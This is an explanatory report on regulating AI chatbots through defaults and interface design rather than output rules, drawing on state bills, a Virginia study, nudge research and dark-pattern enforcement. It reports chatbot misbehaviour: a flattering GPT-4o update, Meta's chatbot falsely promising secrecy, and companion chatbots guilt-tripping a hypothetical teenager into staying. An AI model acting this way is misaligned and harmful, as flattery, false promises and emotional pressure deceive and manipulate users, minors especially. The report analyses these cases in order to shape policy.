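# Regulating AI Defaults and Interface Design Instead of Outputs

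## Design rules, output rules and the problems they address

Governments can regulate what AI chatbots say or how companies build them. An *output rule* is a legal requirement on what an AI system may or must say, such as a ban on sexual content in chats with children or a duty to give a crisis hotline number to a user who mentions suicide. A *design rule* is a legal requirement on a product's settings, features or techniques that applies whatever topic the user brings up, such as a duty to make closing an account as easy as opening one.

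American states are quickly writing both design rules and output rules. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in the year. The first state laws, from 2025, mostly required companies to tell users that they were talking to a machine and to have a plan for users in crisis. Many of the 2026 bills go further and restrict how companies tune chatbots to keep people talking. Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology. The study recommends regulating design features instead of content.

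### Defaults, dark patterns, manipulation and overreliance

A *default* is the setting or behaviour a user gets without choosing anything. ChatGPT saves every chat unless the user deletes it or opens a temporary one, as Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) note in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Permission to train future models on the user's chats is also commonly on by default.

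An *affordance* is an action that a product makes possible and visible, such as ending a chat or deleting its memory. Visibility matters as much as possibility, because people can't use a delete option if it is four menus deep and they never find it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit accounts relevant to teenagers, proposes affordances for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. These affordances would let users inspect, correct, pause, reset or end whatever the system has stored about the relationship.

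A *dark pattern* is an interface design that deceives or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. The term comes from web design, and Joshi and colleagues found 37 such patterns that could apply to chatbots. One example is a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests a break after a long session. A large black button is labelled "keep chatting", while the exit is a line of small plain text reading "This was helpful", with nothing to show that it closes the chat. Joshi and colleagues count a design as a dark pattern even if nobody intended it to mislead. Their definition is also broader than the legal one, which centres on unfair or deceptive trade practices, so it can include lawful designs.

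*Manipulation* is influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. When the same researchers told Meta's chatbot that they had a secret and pressed it to promise silence, it answered "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". Employees of chatbot companies may read chat logs for moderation, development and research, so a user who confides in the chatbot because of that promise is relying on a falsehood.

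*Overreliance* is accepting an AI system's answer or advice when it is wrong. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together, gets a fluent but mistaken yes, and takes both has relied too much on the system, even though nobody tried to steer them. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that trust in chatbots often depends more on fluency, apparent authority and human-like cues (a name, a voice, first-person speech, claimed feelings) than on accuracy.

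*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, contributes to both manipulation and overreliance, because flattery plays on the wish for approval and makes a wrong answer easier to believe. In other cases the two problems need different remedies. A regulator can reduce manipulation by removing a source of pressure, while overreliance may call for *friction*, an added step or delay that prompts thought before the user acts. People who spot a manipulative design still report that it influenced them, as *AI Watchdog* also notes. Warnings alone therefore seem to be a weak remedy for manipulation, which is one reason to consider changing the product instead of informing its users.

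### Three layers of a chatbot

A company can change a chatbot at three layers. The outermost is the screen and its settings, such as buttons, menus, notifications and the memory switch. Designers set these in advance, and a regulator can inspect them.

The model's general behaviour, as distinct from its interface, is how warm, talkative, deferential or persistent it tends to be across millions of conversations. Training sets most of this. The rest comes from standing instructions, which the provider places before every conversation and users do not normally see. In April 2025 OpenAI adjusted what it called the model's default personality in ChatGPT, found the result overly flattering and withdrew the update within days, as it explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The programmer Simon Willison published a comparison of the standing instructions before and after OpenAI's first attempt at a repair.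 The earlier version told the model to "adapt to the user's tone and preference", which seems merely polite. An OpenAI employee said the instructions had unintended effects.

A default can exist without appearing on any settings page. OpenAI's published framework for its models' behaviour ranks the company's instructions above those of developers who build on the model, and developers' instructions above users'. Most of its guidelines are starting points that developers and users can override, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. A chatbot's cheerful tone is a default in the same sense as a pre-ticked box, but few users realise they can change it.

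The innermost layer is the single reply. It depends on the model's training and standing instructions, on what the user has typed, and on chance, since the model generates words by probability and can answer the same question differently. Nobody at the company writes or approves each reply, but the company still has considerable influence over replies in general. Joshi and colleagues point out that developers can tune a model to prolong conversations or steer people towards a product, and that attempts to tune out bad behaviour do not always succeed.

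On a website, design is easy to distinguish from output. Some cookie banners, for example, let a visitor accept tracking with one click but refuse it only after several. A regulator can require two buttons of equal size on the same screen, and an inspector can confirm compliance with a screenshot. The rule doesn't affect the site's articles. A chatbot's interface, however, is mostly language. Its counterpart to an oversized "accept" button may be a sentence such as "Leaving already?", which the model writes anew each time. The company made the relevant design choice when it trained the model or wrote its instructions, but the user sees the result only as words. In practice, a rule about the chatbot's behavior therefore soon becomes a rule about its output.

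*Reaching the last mile* (2026), a study of health chatbots, shows that design choices can already determine how regulators classify a chatbot and its risk under European law. These choices are the role the chatbot takes on, how far its replies call for action and whether it speaks unprompted.

### One goodbye under different rules

Suppose a fifteen-year-old talks to a companion chatbot most evenings. One night she types that she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it gets lonely whenever she leaves and asks whether it has done something wrong. She apologises and stays for another half hour. Researchers have measured similar replies to goodbyes in commercial apps.

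An output rule would forbid the reply. Washington State has enacted something close to this, as the law firm Hunton reports in *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), effective 1 January 2027, covers operators that know a user is under 18 or that direct their chatbot to minors. They must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user signals a wish to end the conversation, use the chatbot less or delete the account. An operator might do this by retraining the model, adding a standing instruction or filtering replies to farewells. Because the law requires only reasonable measures, a single stray reply would probably not be a violation in itself.

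Such a rule catches only the replies its drafters thought of. If the chatbot instead says it has just remembered an amazing story, the girl may stay just as long without the chatbot simulating any distress. Washington's drafters evidently saw this problem, since a separate item on their list covers statements designed to discourage breaks. The statute is meant to regulate design, and the list's heading, "manipulative engagement techniques", sounds like design, but the statute is worded largely as an output rule because several items on the list describe things the chatbot says.

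A rule on features would regulate how users leave and would not touch the wording of the reply. JCOTS offers "friction-free exit" as a policy option, under which no design may make leaving a chat or deleting an account harder than staying. A company could comply by adding a button that closes the session at one tap, with no further message. But the girl in this case typed her goodbye, so the button would not have helped unless she had tapped it. To cover typed goodbyes, the rule would have to require the software to recognise from her words that she wants to leave and then limit what the model says next, which would make it an output rule.

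One feature rule avoids this by acting much earlier, in training. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) proposes that regulators require companies to separate emotional support from engagement metrics such as time spent, message volume and return visits. A company could then not reward its model for keeping the girl up. This would remove one likely cause of the clinging farewell, but perhaps not every cause, because models are also trained on novels in which people beg someone to stay.

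A rule on defaults would determine what the girl gets if she has chosen nothing. The Virginia study's options include a default model that limits sycophancy, uses no personal pronouns, doesn't imitate empathy, and offers romantic and other intimate functions only through an account. Those functions would be off by default for minors, though a parent could loosen the restrictions. A girl using the default version would get a plain good night. If she has an adult's account, or a parent has switched on the companion persona, the rule gives her no further protection. People who want an emotional attachment to a chatbot are presumably the most likely to switch that persona on, so a default may give the most protection to the people at least risk.

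*When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) reports that China's measures on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, regulate the effect by prohibiting providers from inducing emotional dependence. Whether a companion's reply to a goodbye broke that rule would depend on whether it fostered dependence, and providers would have to work out which features to change. In response to the measures, several large providers restricted or withdrew the functions that let users create their own characters, while other companion services made adjustments and continued.

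### The case for design rules

Supporters first argue that design rules are neutral between viewpoints. Megan Iorio (2026) makes this argument for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, in *To protect kids online, don’t ban them from social media. Regulate design*. She describes one teenager whose feed keeps showing her posts that worsen her worries about her body, and another whose feed is full of harmless memes. Both scroll compulsively because the same system profiles them and shows them whatever holds their attention. Restricting content would help at most the first teenager. Banning profiling to maximise time online would help both, and the government would not have to decide which posts are bad.

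The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that if chatbot outputs had no constitutional protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. A rule on exit buttons gives officials no such power, which is an attraction of regulating design instead of outputs. But Iorio is writing about social media, where endless scrolling can be separated from the posts. Her argument applies much better to a chatbot's buttons and training incentives than to its tone.

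A design rule can apply from the day a product launches, whereas most of the safeguards in the 2026 bills start working only after a user shows distress, when the chatbot must supply a hotline number. The Future of Privacy Forum found no bill that required session limits or the automatic ending of risky conversations. Design rules can also address harm that no single message contains. For example, many kind replies may each be unobjectionable but together crowd out a person's friends. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* argues that reliance builds up over many exchanges and that regulators should look at the whole course of use.

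Changing a default affects many users at once. OpenAI's flattering update changed the default for ChatGPT's users at large, and the company undid it with one rollback, without having to find and correct individual replies. But a badly chosen mandatory default would also affect everybody at once.

### The case against them

The most serious objection is that many design rules are really restrictions on speech. In *Regulating platform risk and design*, Daphne Keller (2024) writes that lawmakers who cannot ban lawful but offensive speech often demand better "systems" or "design features" in the hope that platforms will remove it. She asked a version of ChatGPT customised for regulatory questions what a company would have to do under the Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed American law of this kind. It listed nine categories of content to keep from children. A chatbot's reading is poor evidence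 of what a law means, as Keller partly concedes, but she argues that a nervous compliance department could easily produce the same list. She accepts that some laws do regulate design rather than speech, for instance on privacy and competition, but says the two kinds can be hard to tell apart.

The charge is stronger for chatbots because the disputed feature is often a sentence. *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, discusses a lawsuit in which a mother blames a companion chatbot for her son's death. It argues that the alleged harm came entirely from the chatbot's words, so the claim concerns content however the lawyers label it. The same argument could be made about the guilt-laden goodbye, which keeps the girl up because of what it means.

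Washington's law also covers "excessive praise" intended to foster attachment and "suggestive dialogue" with minors. The Reason Foundation objected in *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) that such vague terms would encourage lawsuits over tone, context and intent, and that companies would protect themselves by restricting harmless conversations too. It recommended clear, testable requirements for specific product features. This objection tends to support rules on buttons and settings over rules on a chatbot's manner.

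Those narrower rules have a different problem because they act on harm indirectly. An easy exit helps only people who want to leave, and a feature that hurts one user may help another. Follow-up questions, for example, can keep someone in an unhealthily long session or teach a beginner how to use the tool. JCOTS concedes that there is little population-level evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm. It still recommends legislation, because some users have suffered extreme harm and because companies hold most of the data that could settle the question. Its proposal would require companies to report incidents and risk assessments.

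## How defaults steer people and when required defaults hold

Several of the proposals for chatbots rely on defaults, because a default changes what most people get while leaving everyone free to choose something else. The usual model is the workplace pension. *When Nudges Fail* (2013), by the law professor Lauren Willis, reports a study of American employers that enrolled new staff automatically but let them leave. Over 85 percent took part, nearly double the earlier share. Those employers had no reason to talk their staff out of the plan, whereas a chatbot company may well want its users to leave a default that the law has imposed.

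### Why people keep a default

The simplest explanation for why people keep defaults is that doing so takes no effort, whereas changing a setting means finding it, understanding it and making a decision. People may also read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it, which researchers call implied endorsement. The third explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. People treat the preset option as something they already have, so switching feels like giving it up. A user might leave a chatbot's memory on because the switch is hard to find, because she assumes the company chose sensibly, or because turning it off would feel like losing something.

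*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared people who had to opt out of something with people who had to opt in. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation between the two groups. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the share of people who ended up with the option was 27 percentage points higher when it was the default. The results varied widely. Forty-six were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were negative.

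To find out why, the researchers had two trained raters score how strongly each study's design was likely to trigger each explanation. Designs that suggested a recommendation, or that made the default look like the status quo, had larger effects. Effort made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence because few of the studies varied effort much. Real policies sometimes do. Chile, for example, once let people refuse organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* compared six kinds of intervention and found the largest average effect, d = 0.52, for those that changed how much effort a choice took.

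A regulator can't easily rely on users seeing a legally required default as an endorsement, because the company controls the screen and can present the default as a recommendation or as an annoying restriction that the user will want to lift. Decision time also matters. In the experiments behind *The Limits of Defaults*, defaults had a clear advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer.

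### How far to trust the numbers

Defaults are one kind of *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves all the options open. Evidence for nudges in general has drawn heavy criticism for publication bias. Journals tend to publish striking results, so an average of published studies can be far too high. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 400 effects from over 200 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and got 0.04. Their method combines models of how likely different results are to be published with models of whether imprecise studies report bigger effects, giving the most weight to the models that predict the data best.

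*How well do nudges work*, a summary of the Mertens study, places defaults in a group of nudges that change the structure of a decision. Maier and colleagues cut the average effect for this group from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and called the evidence undecided. The group includes other techniques, so 0.12 is not an estimate for defaults alone. For nudges that only give people information, the average fell from 0.25 to zero.

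Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticizes this correction, pointing out that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around their middle. That assumption leads to an estimate that many studies in which nudges backfired went unpublished. Such studies may exist, but the data are also consistent with most nudges doing almost nothing and a few working well. Using only positive results, Replication Index estimates a corrected average of 0.37. But excluding every nudge that backfired guarantees a positive average, so a regulator can't use this figure to predict what the next nudge will do.

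*Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025), a review of 14 earlier meta-analyses, did not settle the matter. It found a small positive effect that was indistinguishable from zero after correction, and rated most of the meta-analyses as poor in quality.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tested the studies in their meta-analysis for publication bias. If anything, studies with larger effects seemed to be missing, and adjusting for this raised the average effect from 0.68 to 0.80. They advised caution because such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Defaults probably do influence people, and even some sceptics about nudging accept this. But 0.68 could be too high, and an average across studies of pension forms and organ-donor cards is a poor predictor of how a default setting in a chatbot app would affect users.

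### The arithmetic of switching a default

Let *o* be the share of users who opt out when a feature is on by default, and *i* the share who opt in when it is off by default. With the default on, a share 1 − *o* has the feature. With the default off, a share *i* has it. Switching the default from on to off therefore lowers use by

1 − *o* − *i*.

With invented rates of *o* = 10% and *i* = 15%, use falls from 90% to 15%, a drop of 75 points. If the company keeps prompting users until 70% have opted in, which the law still allows, use falls only to 70%, a drop of 20 points.

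The 27-point average from the yes-or-no experiments is this same quantity, so *o* and *i* must have added up to about 73% in a typical study. If nobody picks an option just to defy the default, 27 people in a hundred take whichever option is the default, and each of the other 73 makes the same choice under either default. A 75-point drop would be exceptional, since the pension study implies a drop of about 40 points.

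A drop in use can also overstate the drop in harm. Suppose everyone has a feature turned on, and a tenth of users suffer nine-tenths of the harm from it. A new law then turns it off by default, and 70% of the heavily affected users switch it back on, compared with 10% of the rest. Use falls by 84%, but total harm falls by only 36%, assuming harm within each group is proportional to use.

### When the company wants users to leave

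Willis argues that required defaults fail when a company profits from moving people off them. Her main case is bank overdrafts in the United States. Banks used to let customers overspend with a debit card or at a cash machine and then charge a fee, which averaged $27. For a $20 overdraft repaid after a week, a $27 fee equals an annual interest rate of about 7,000%. By one estimate, Americans paid $20 billion in these fees in 2009. About 14% of bank customers overdrew five or more times a year, and they paid over 90% of all overdraft fees.

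In 2010 new federal rules barred banks from charging overdraft fees on ATM withdrawals and one-time debit card purchases unless the customer had agreed to the coverage. For everyone else, the bank would decline the payment without a fee. The regulators cited research showing that people tend to keep the default in pension plans, and they expected most bank customers to do the same. They also expected banks to resist, so they required banks to get consent through an active step, explain the choice in a separate notice, and give customers who refused the same account terms.

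Banks mostly got round the default without breaking those rules. Some made new customers tick either yes or no when opening an account, so refusing took as much effort as agreeing. Some blocked online banking until the customer had answered. Banks also sent staff to stand by cash machines and telephoned people who often overdrew. Only agreeing stopped the requests, and in one survey almost half of those who had agreed gave stopping the marketing as one of their reasons.

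The banks also used loss aversion to persuade customers to opt in. They asked existing customers for consent before the rules took effect, when agreeing meant keeping what they had, and used slogans such as "Don't lose your ATM and Debit Card Overdraft Protection". Many customers misunderstood the offer. In another survey, 60% of those who had agreed did so partly to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but no such fee existed.

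By the end of 2010, customers at a group of large banks had consented to coverage on 15% of all accounts. Among customers with more than ten overdrafts in the first half of the year, 45% had consented, and at the banks with the most consents, 66% of these heavy users had. Even if nobody had turned coverage down before the rules (*o* = 0), coverage fell by only 34 points among heavy users at those banks, compared with 85 points across all accounts. One estimate is that total overdraft revenue fell by under 15%, but that revenue includes fees on cheques and regular payments, which the new default did not cover, and the average fee had also risen.

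Willis cites a 2012 survey as evidence that the heavy users did not simply want the coverage. Over three-quarters of respondents who had overdrawn said they would rather have the card declined than pay $35. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people want at the till. Stronger evidence is that over half of those who had paid one of these fees in the past year did not believe they had ever agreed to the coverage.

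She concludes that a required default fails to hold when four conditions are all present: the company opposes it, the company can reach the customer, the choice is confusing, and customers are unsure what they want. Confusion and uncertainty normally help a default, because people who can't decide tend to do nothing, but a company that opposes the default can use the same doubts to talk them into switching.

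*Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) argues that people can abandon a default even when no one urges them to. It separates the effort of changing a setting from the effort of learning enough to change it wisely. When the change takes one click but understanding it takes an hour, people may switch on a hunch. Even in pensions, about 60% of employees opted out of the old default of saving nothing, and a similar share opted out of the later default of saving 3% of pay. Much of this switching was poorly informed. Most chatbot settings are also easier to change than to understand, since a switch takes a second to flip and few users could say what follows from letting a company train on their chats.

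### Defaults in chatbots

A chatbot company can ask users to change a required default at the point in a conversation when they are most likely to agree. This costs the company almost nothing, whereas a bank had to pay someone to stand next to the cash machine and ask customers. The company will try harder if the setting is worth more to it.

*Training on chats.* Training on chats gives the company data but gives the user no visible benefit, so few users would look for the switch that allows it. A default of off should therefore hold unless the company campaigns against it. Anthropic's change to its consumer terms shows what a campaign can look like. Anthropic had not previously trained its models on ordinary consumer chats by default. In August 2025 it began asking users of its chatbot, Claude, to accept new terms in a pop-up. The pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and, in smaller print,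 a switch that permitted training and was already on. Anyone who pressed the button without turning off the switch gave permission, which also extended storage of new chats from 30 days to five years. Existing users had to choose by a deadline that autumn to keep using Claude.

People usually dismiss such a pop-up in a hurry, which is when defaults influence them most. If a law had required the switch to start in the off position, hurried users would have tended to leave training off. The law would not have stopped the company from asking again the following week. Cookie consent banners have the same weakness.

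*Memory.* The user does benefit from memory, because she no longer has to explain her job or her allergies in every chat. Opt-in rates could be high for that reason, so a high rate would not show that anyone had been manipulated. But each time she repeats herself, the chatbot can mention that it could remember this if she turned memory on. The reminder would be true, and it would come up far more often than a bank's phone call. Memory also lets a chatbot adapt its tone to a user's psychological profile, which JCOTS, the Virginia commission, lists among the features linked to emotional manipulation.

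*Follow-up questions.* Few users are likely to have firm views on whether a chatbot should end its answers with a question, so most would probably keep the default. The company's interest depends on how it earns money. A service that sells advertising gains from longer chats. One that charges a flat monthly fee pays for the computing behind every extra reply, so it may not strongly resist a rule that turns these questions off by default, though it still wants subscribers to come back.

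*Personality* is the hardest default to write into law, because a chatbot must have some manner and a rule can't require it to be turned off. Companies put work into that manner. Anthropic, for instance, describes training Claude to build a "warm relationship" with users while wanting them not to see more in it than there is. A rule can require a less flattering default, but someone then has to decide how much flattery is too much. Users may also prefer the flattering version when they compare the two side by side, which would make it easy to sell.

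### Virginia's proposals

The most detailed plan for chatbot defaults, none of which is law, comes from an August 2026 study by JCOTS, a Virginia commission. *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action* (Hendrix, 2026) interviews the study's author, who explains that the state legislature sent the commission two chatbot bills that had failed earlier in the year, and that the study offers legislators options for another attempt.

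JCOTS would cover all AI chatbots, including general ones such as ChatGPT, and would hold both developers and the companies that deploy their models responsible. A product could qualify for an exemption through a risk assessment or built-in limits, such as keeping no memory between conversations. The options on design and user choice appear below, with an assessment of how easily a company could reverse each one by asking users to switch.

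| Proposal | Who could change the setting | Could prompting undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Default model with limited sycophancy | Any user, through an account | Yes, easily |
| Default model without human-like cues, such as personal pronouns or imitated empathy | Any user, through an account | Yes, easily |
| Default model incapable of sexual, romantic or erotic conversation | Any adult, through an account | Yes, for users who have or will open an account |
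| Other risky features, such as follow-on questions, off until the user opts in | Any user | Yes, easily |
| Minors' accounts: no training on chats and no data kept between chats | A parent or guardian | Partly, since the parent must agree |
| Minors' accounts: no intimate functions | A parent or guardian | Partly, since the parent must agree |
| Permanent notice that the chatbot is not human, break reminders every two hours, usage summaries, and an exit no harder than staying | Nobody | No |

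The account requirement is a weaker barrier than it looks, because many people already have an account and could reach the companion version with one tap. It does add a step for people who use a chatbot without logging in. The plain default might even help sell the companion version, since a chatbot that may not say "I" or sound sympathetic could seem stilted, and a button offering a friendlier version would seem to fix that. None of the options limits how often a company may show that button or what the company may say about it.

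Turning romance off by default does little for people who are looking for a companion. It still protects someone who came for homework help and would otherwise have drifted into a romance, provided the chatbot doesn't suggest one.

The defaults for minors should hold better, because the company can reach the teenager in the chat, but a parent controls the setting. Companies could still write to parents, and teenagers could nag their parents or use an adult's account. JCOTS does not recommend a particular way of checking age. Its specific options on training and stored data apply only to minors' accounts, so adults' chats would keep whatever default the company chose. The European Union is considering its own off-by-default rules.

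Virginia could make the adult defaults stickier by also regulating how users change them. It might let the company ask users only once a year, in neutral terms, whether they want to switch, forbid the chatbot from bringing up the setting in conversation, or make users wait a day before a new personality takes effect. Willis considers similar measures for banks, including extra steps before a switch and a required period on the default. She warns that rules strong enough to work start to restrict what people can choose, when the appeal of a default was that it left them the choice. Forbidding the chatbot from bringing up the setting would also regulate its outputs.

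## What dark-pattern enforcement has achieved

Shops, games and websites already have to follow rules on how they ask people to switch, subscribe or stay. Enforcement of those rules is the best available evidence of what design rules achieve when a company has reason to resist them, although nearly all of it concerns buttons and menus rather than conversation.

### How well dark patterns work

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) measured how many people a dark pattern can sway. The researchers gave large samples of American adults, weighted to match the census, what looked like an ordinary survey. Background questions took up the first ten of the fifteen minutes, according to Strahilevitz's 2022 slides of the same title for California's privacy regulator. The researchers then offered everyone a data-protection plan, free at first and billed monthly afterwards,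 and randomly assigned people to different versions of the offer.

The control group saw plain buttons to accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted. In the mild version, the buttons read "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". To refuse, people had to click "Other options" and then choose a sentence saying that they did not want to protect their data. Acceptance rose to 25.8%. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft, each with a countdown before the person could move on, and a confusingly worded final question. In that version, 41.9% accepted.

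Mild dark patterns are more worrying for a regulator than aggressive ones because they more than doubled sign-ups without causing a backlash. The aggressive ones made people angry, so a company using them might at least lose customers. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild patterns. Among people shown dark patterns, a higher price did not noticeably reduce the number who accepted.

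A second experiment tested dark patterns one at a time. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best. Loaded wording and claims about what other people were choosing had moderate effects, and "act now" messages had no effect.

The plan in these experiments was fictitious, and a sign-up in a survey does not show how long someone would have kept paying. But a field experiment on real browsing, described in an early draft by Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024), had similar results. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly varied the design of cookie banners. Hiding the options behind one extra click raised consent the most, while changing only the banner's look had smaller effects. A rule against extra clicks would therefore target a strong technique, and it would be easy to enforce because inspectors can easily count clicks.

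UChicago Computer Science's *Designed to Deceive* adds to the evidence that warnings are a weak remedy. It describes a simulated streaming service that used dark patterns to ask more than 1,500 people for their data, and concludes that knowing about such patterns is not enough to resist them.

### What regulators have to prove

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against business practices that are deceptive or unfair. A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. If the company aims the practice at children, the test is how an ordinary child would understand it.

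A practice is *unfair* if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test can catch designs that contain no false statement, such as a purchase button that players keep hitting by accident. But it suits financial harm better than emotional harm, which ordinarily does not make a practice unfair under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness.

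A chatbot that falsely promises to keep a secret could well meet the FTC's deception test. A chatbot that keeps a teenager up for another half hour by saying it is lonely when she tries to leave is a harder case. The FTC would have to argue that the claim of loneliness was false and affected her decision to stay, or link the design to a more serious injury.

Congress passed a narrower law for subscriptions in 2010, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). It covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying, as when a free trial turns into a paid plan. The seller must do the following:

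- disclose all material terms clearly before taking billing details
- get the customer's express informed consent before charging
- provide a simple way to stop the charges.

Courts can impose civil penalties for violating ROSCA, but generally not for a company's first violation of the broader ban on deceptive practices. The law became more useful to the FTC in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not recover consumers' money in court under the provision it had usually relied on. ROSCA would apply to a paid companion app that hides its cancel button, but not to a free one that makes it hard to end a chat.

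Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A separate directive requires consent for most tracking cookies, and in 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. These conditions matter only when a company relies on consent, and the GDPR also lets companies use data for their "legitimate interests" without asking first. Meta relies on that provision to train AI models on European users' public posts, and lets users object.

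The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to a general design rule. Article 25 forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lets the European Commission issue guidance on particular practices, including making a service harder to leave than to join and repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made, a tactic American banks used to move customers off the overdraft default.

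Article 25 has large exclusions, however. It does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers, so it excludes most cookie banners and sales tricks. It also exempts small companies and applies only to services that store users' material and distribute it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside that definition, though a companion app with a public gallery of user-made characters might fall within it. The proposed Digital Fairness Act may close some of these gaps.

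In December 2025 the Commission used the article against the social network X. It fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because X's paid "verified" badges misled users about which accounts were genuine.

*Towards an Empowerment-Based Regulation of Dark Patterns* (Lechevalier, 2024) describes the European framework as relatively precise and American lawmakers as more restrained. Yet the largest payments over dark patterns have come from American cases, which suggests that precise rules matter less than an agency's willingness to sue and the penalties it can seek.

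### The main cases

**Epic Games.** In December 2022 the FTC accused Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, of laying out its buttons so that players bought things by accident. Players could incur charges while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Until 2018 children could also spend money without any action by the cardholder, and Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. The FTC cited more than a million user complaints and repeated employee warnings. It also alleged that Epic had used internal testing to make its cancel and refund features harder to find.

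Epic agreed to pay $245 million for refunds. The order bars it from charging players without their affirmative consent and from locking accounts over disputed charges.

Epic paid another $275 million in a parallel children's privacy case that partly concerned a default setting. Fortnite had live voice and text chat switched on for everyone, and the FTC alleged that strangers had used it to bully and harass children and teenagers. Epic eventually added an off switch, which the FTC described as hard to find. The order requires chat to be off by default for children and teenagers. The FTC treated the default setting itself as an unfair practice. It could try the same theory on a chatbot's settings without a new law, but no court has tested the theory because Epic settled.

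The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over its Prime subscription. *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (Smith, 2025) reports the agency's allegation that some checkout buttons did not make clear that pressing them also enrolled the customer in Prime. Amazon staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. According to the FTC's complaint, the process involved four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

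Much of the evidence against Amazon came from its internal documents. According to the FTC, employees wrote that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world" and called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled on 25 September 2025, days after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing.

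The company agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. The refunds average about $43 per customer, with a maximum of $51, when a year of Prime cost $139. By Smith's figures, Prime subscriptions brought in more than $44 billion in the year before the settlement, so the $2.5 billion total equals about three weeks of that revenue.

The order also regulates Amazon's screens. Amazon must offer a clear button for declining Prime, and may no longer use one that reads "No, I don't want Free Shipping". During sign-up, it must state the price, the renewal terms and how to cancel. Customers must be able to cancel by the same method they used to join, without difficulty, cost or delay. Amazon must also pay for an independent supervisor, who according to the FTC checks the distribution of refunds, not the design of the screens. Separately,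 Amazon must keep records of the screens, which the agency can inspect.

**French cookie banners.** In decisions dated 31 December 2021, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. On Facebook, the button for refusing was labelled "Accept Cookies". The CNIL gave both companies three months to make refusing as easy as accepting, with a further penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay.

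An inspector could prove this breach by opening the websites and counting clicks, without internal emails or evidence of intent. The same test would work on a chatbot's buttons but not on its tone.

The first fine evidently did not make Google cautious about consent everywhere. In September 2025 the CNIL fined the company again, this time €325 million, for conduct that included steering people towards advertising cookies when they created an account and showing adverts among Gmail messages without consent.

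### The fate of the click-to-cancel rule

Orders like Amazon's bind one company at a time. In October 2024 the FTC tried to apply the same principle to subscription sellers generally, with a rule that cancelling must be as simple as signing up. Covington's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025) reports that the commissioners adopted it three to two, with both Republicans opposed. The Republican-led commission that took over in 2025 still defended the whole rule in court.

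The Eighth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, struck down the FTC's click-to-cancel rule on procedural grounds on 8 July 2025, shortly before its main provisions were due to take effect. If a proposed rule would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, the FTC must first publish an analysis of its costs, benefits and alternatives. Mondaq's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC's Click-to-Cancel Negative Option Rule* explains that the agency had wrongly estimated the effect to be below that figure and skipped the analysis. A judge within the agency later found that the cost would exceed the threshold, but the FTC finalised the rule without going back to do the analysis.

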